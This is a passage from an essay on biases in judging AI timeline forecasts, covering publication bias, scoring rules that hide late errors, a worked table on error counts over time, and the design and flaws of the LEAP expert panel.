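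According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, people who expect AI soon have more reason to say so in public, because the claim is more surprising and urgent and publishers prefer it. Muehlhauser suspects that many early AI scientists were sceptical but saw no point in writing about it. Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also reach people with nothing exciting to say, and their median dates are up to about a decade later than those from public statements by similar people.

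The way collectors record forecasts can add to the effect. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. An earlier version of the 2012 data included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. The collectors also included several people who had said that AI would come within 70 years, but not those who had answered the same question with "much later" or "never".

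People remember late forecasts selectively too, which is why the hundred-year remark about Go is so well known. A collection of famous forecasts will therefore contain large errors in both directions. Which direction is more common depends on whether the collector started with surprises, such as AlphaGo, or with broken promises.

Many of the broken promises, including most of the deadlines for driverless cars, were goals, product plans or sales claims rather than forecasts. When a company misses its own target, that shows the target was too ambitious, but it doesn't show what date the company's engineers would have given if asked privately when they thought success would be 50% likely.

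The scoring rule can also hide errors in one direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of 11, with one hit, an olympiad gold medal by 2025, and four misses, including Hinton's forecast about radiologists. All four misses were too early, because a prediction that something will happen by a given date can't be scored as too late. If someone predicts that an event will happen by 2040 and it happens in 2026, this method records a hit, although the forecast may have been 14 years too late. Brooks's "no earlier than" dates hide the opposite error, forecasts that were too early.

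### How the count changes with the year

Suppose four people each made a forecast in 2010 about a different event. Two of the forecasts were exactly ten years too early, and two were exactly ten years too late. This table shows what a critic would find at the end of four different years.

| Forecast for | Happens in | Error in 2016 | Error in 2021 | Error in 2026 | Error in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
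| 2015 | 2025 | −1 so far | −6 so far | −10 | −10 |
| 2020 | 2030 | open | −1 so far | −6 so far | −10 |
| 2030 | 2020 | open | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 2040 | 2030 | open | open | open | +10 |
| **Too early : too late** | | **1 : 0** | **2 : 1** | **2 : 1** | **2 : 2** |
| **Counting only events that have happened** | | **none** | **0 : 1** | **1 : 1** | **2 : 2** |

The group's forecasts have no bias, but nobody could know that before 2030. When an event happens before its forecast date, the full error is known at once, but when the date passes without the event, the error grows each year until the event happens. In 2021, a critic who counts overdue forecasts finds that the group tends to predict events too early, while a critic who counts only events that have happened finds that it tends to predict them too late.

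Michie's poll shows how slowly forecasts can be counted as wrong. By the end of 1992, 17 of the 63 scientists had been proved wrong, and by the end of 2022, 37 had, all because their forecasts were too early. Some of the 26 who chose "more than 50 years" may have meant several centuries, but nobody can count their forecasts as too late until human-level AI exists.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how suddenly a forecast can turn out to be wrong. Before the proof appeared, no tally of errors would have included the Metaculus median forecast. Afterwards, it was one of the largest errors on record.

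### A fair test, and how far LEAP meets it

A fair test would use a list of questions, with criteria for what counts as a yes, written before anyone knew the answers. It would put the same questions to several kinds of forecaster and score every item, including the dull ones. It would also give the year of scoring and count overdue forecasts as wrong so far.

LEAP, the panel that Murphy and colleagues run, comes closest among current projects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey that began in June 2025, with new questions about once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers, as well as superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words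 explaining their answers. They also answer some questions again later, so changes in the forecasts can't come simply from asking different people, as they could in Grace's surveys.

The heads of AI companies are the main missing group. They publicly predict much earlier dates than the panel does, but they don't answer the panel's questions, so nobody can compare the two sets of forecasts directly.

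The panel's criteria vary in quality, but some are precise, such as the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In the survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the experts' median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, which makes the 2030 forecast nearly five years too late. But a reader noted that the set had only 15 problems. A score of 33% is five problems solved and 14% is about two, so a few lucky solutions could explain much of the difference.

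A test can also change after people have made their forecasts. METR, for example, has replaced the version of the test it uses to measure time horizons. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. Someone who correctly forecast a fourfold rise on the old version would therefore look too cautious on the new one, where the rise would be about 5.3 times. The estimate is rough with so few systems, but the difference is a good reason to name the version in the forecasting question.

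Like the question about AGI, some others depend on the panel's own opinion. For one about general progress, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and forecast what share of the panel would then choose each description as the best match for what had happened.

Critics objected that even the slow description assumed a great deal of progress and left no option for anyone who expected less. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. The researchers replied that such a person could choose "slow" as the "best match". The slow description also has AI rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems, and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 have already gone beyond that. Household robots, however, still fail at most real tasks. The final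 answer will therefore depend on how much weight panellists give to each field, which the question doesn't specify.

The second criticism led to a correction. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each description, but it first reported the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose a panellist is 70% sure that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. The most likely share is 100%, but the average share is 70%, and the question didn't make clear which to give. After a blogger who writes as titotal explained the problem, the institute reworded its paper and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid description.

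LEAP has also asked when AI will forecast as well as superforecasters do. On this question superforecasters are the specialists in the established method, so they lack their usual neutrality. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary left out qualifications that appear in the full report. The company has an obvious interest, but anyone can check the complaint against the report.

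*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was about 20 points. Future panels could include AI systems, which have no careers to protect, though the companies that build them would still have an interest in the answers.

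No project can yet score everything on its list. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* warned that the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and recommended mixing them with questions that resolve sooner. LEAP does this, with many questions due in 2026, 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes that the 2030 questions from its earlier tournament will show whether people who are accurate over a few years are also accurate over longer periods. But LEAP's three years end in 2028. When its panel forecasts that something will happen by 2040, the only error that can be confirmed before then is that the forecast was too late, because the event has already happened. The first counts of its long-range forecasts will therefore show mostly late errors, whether or not the panel tends to forecast late.
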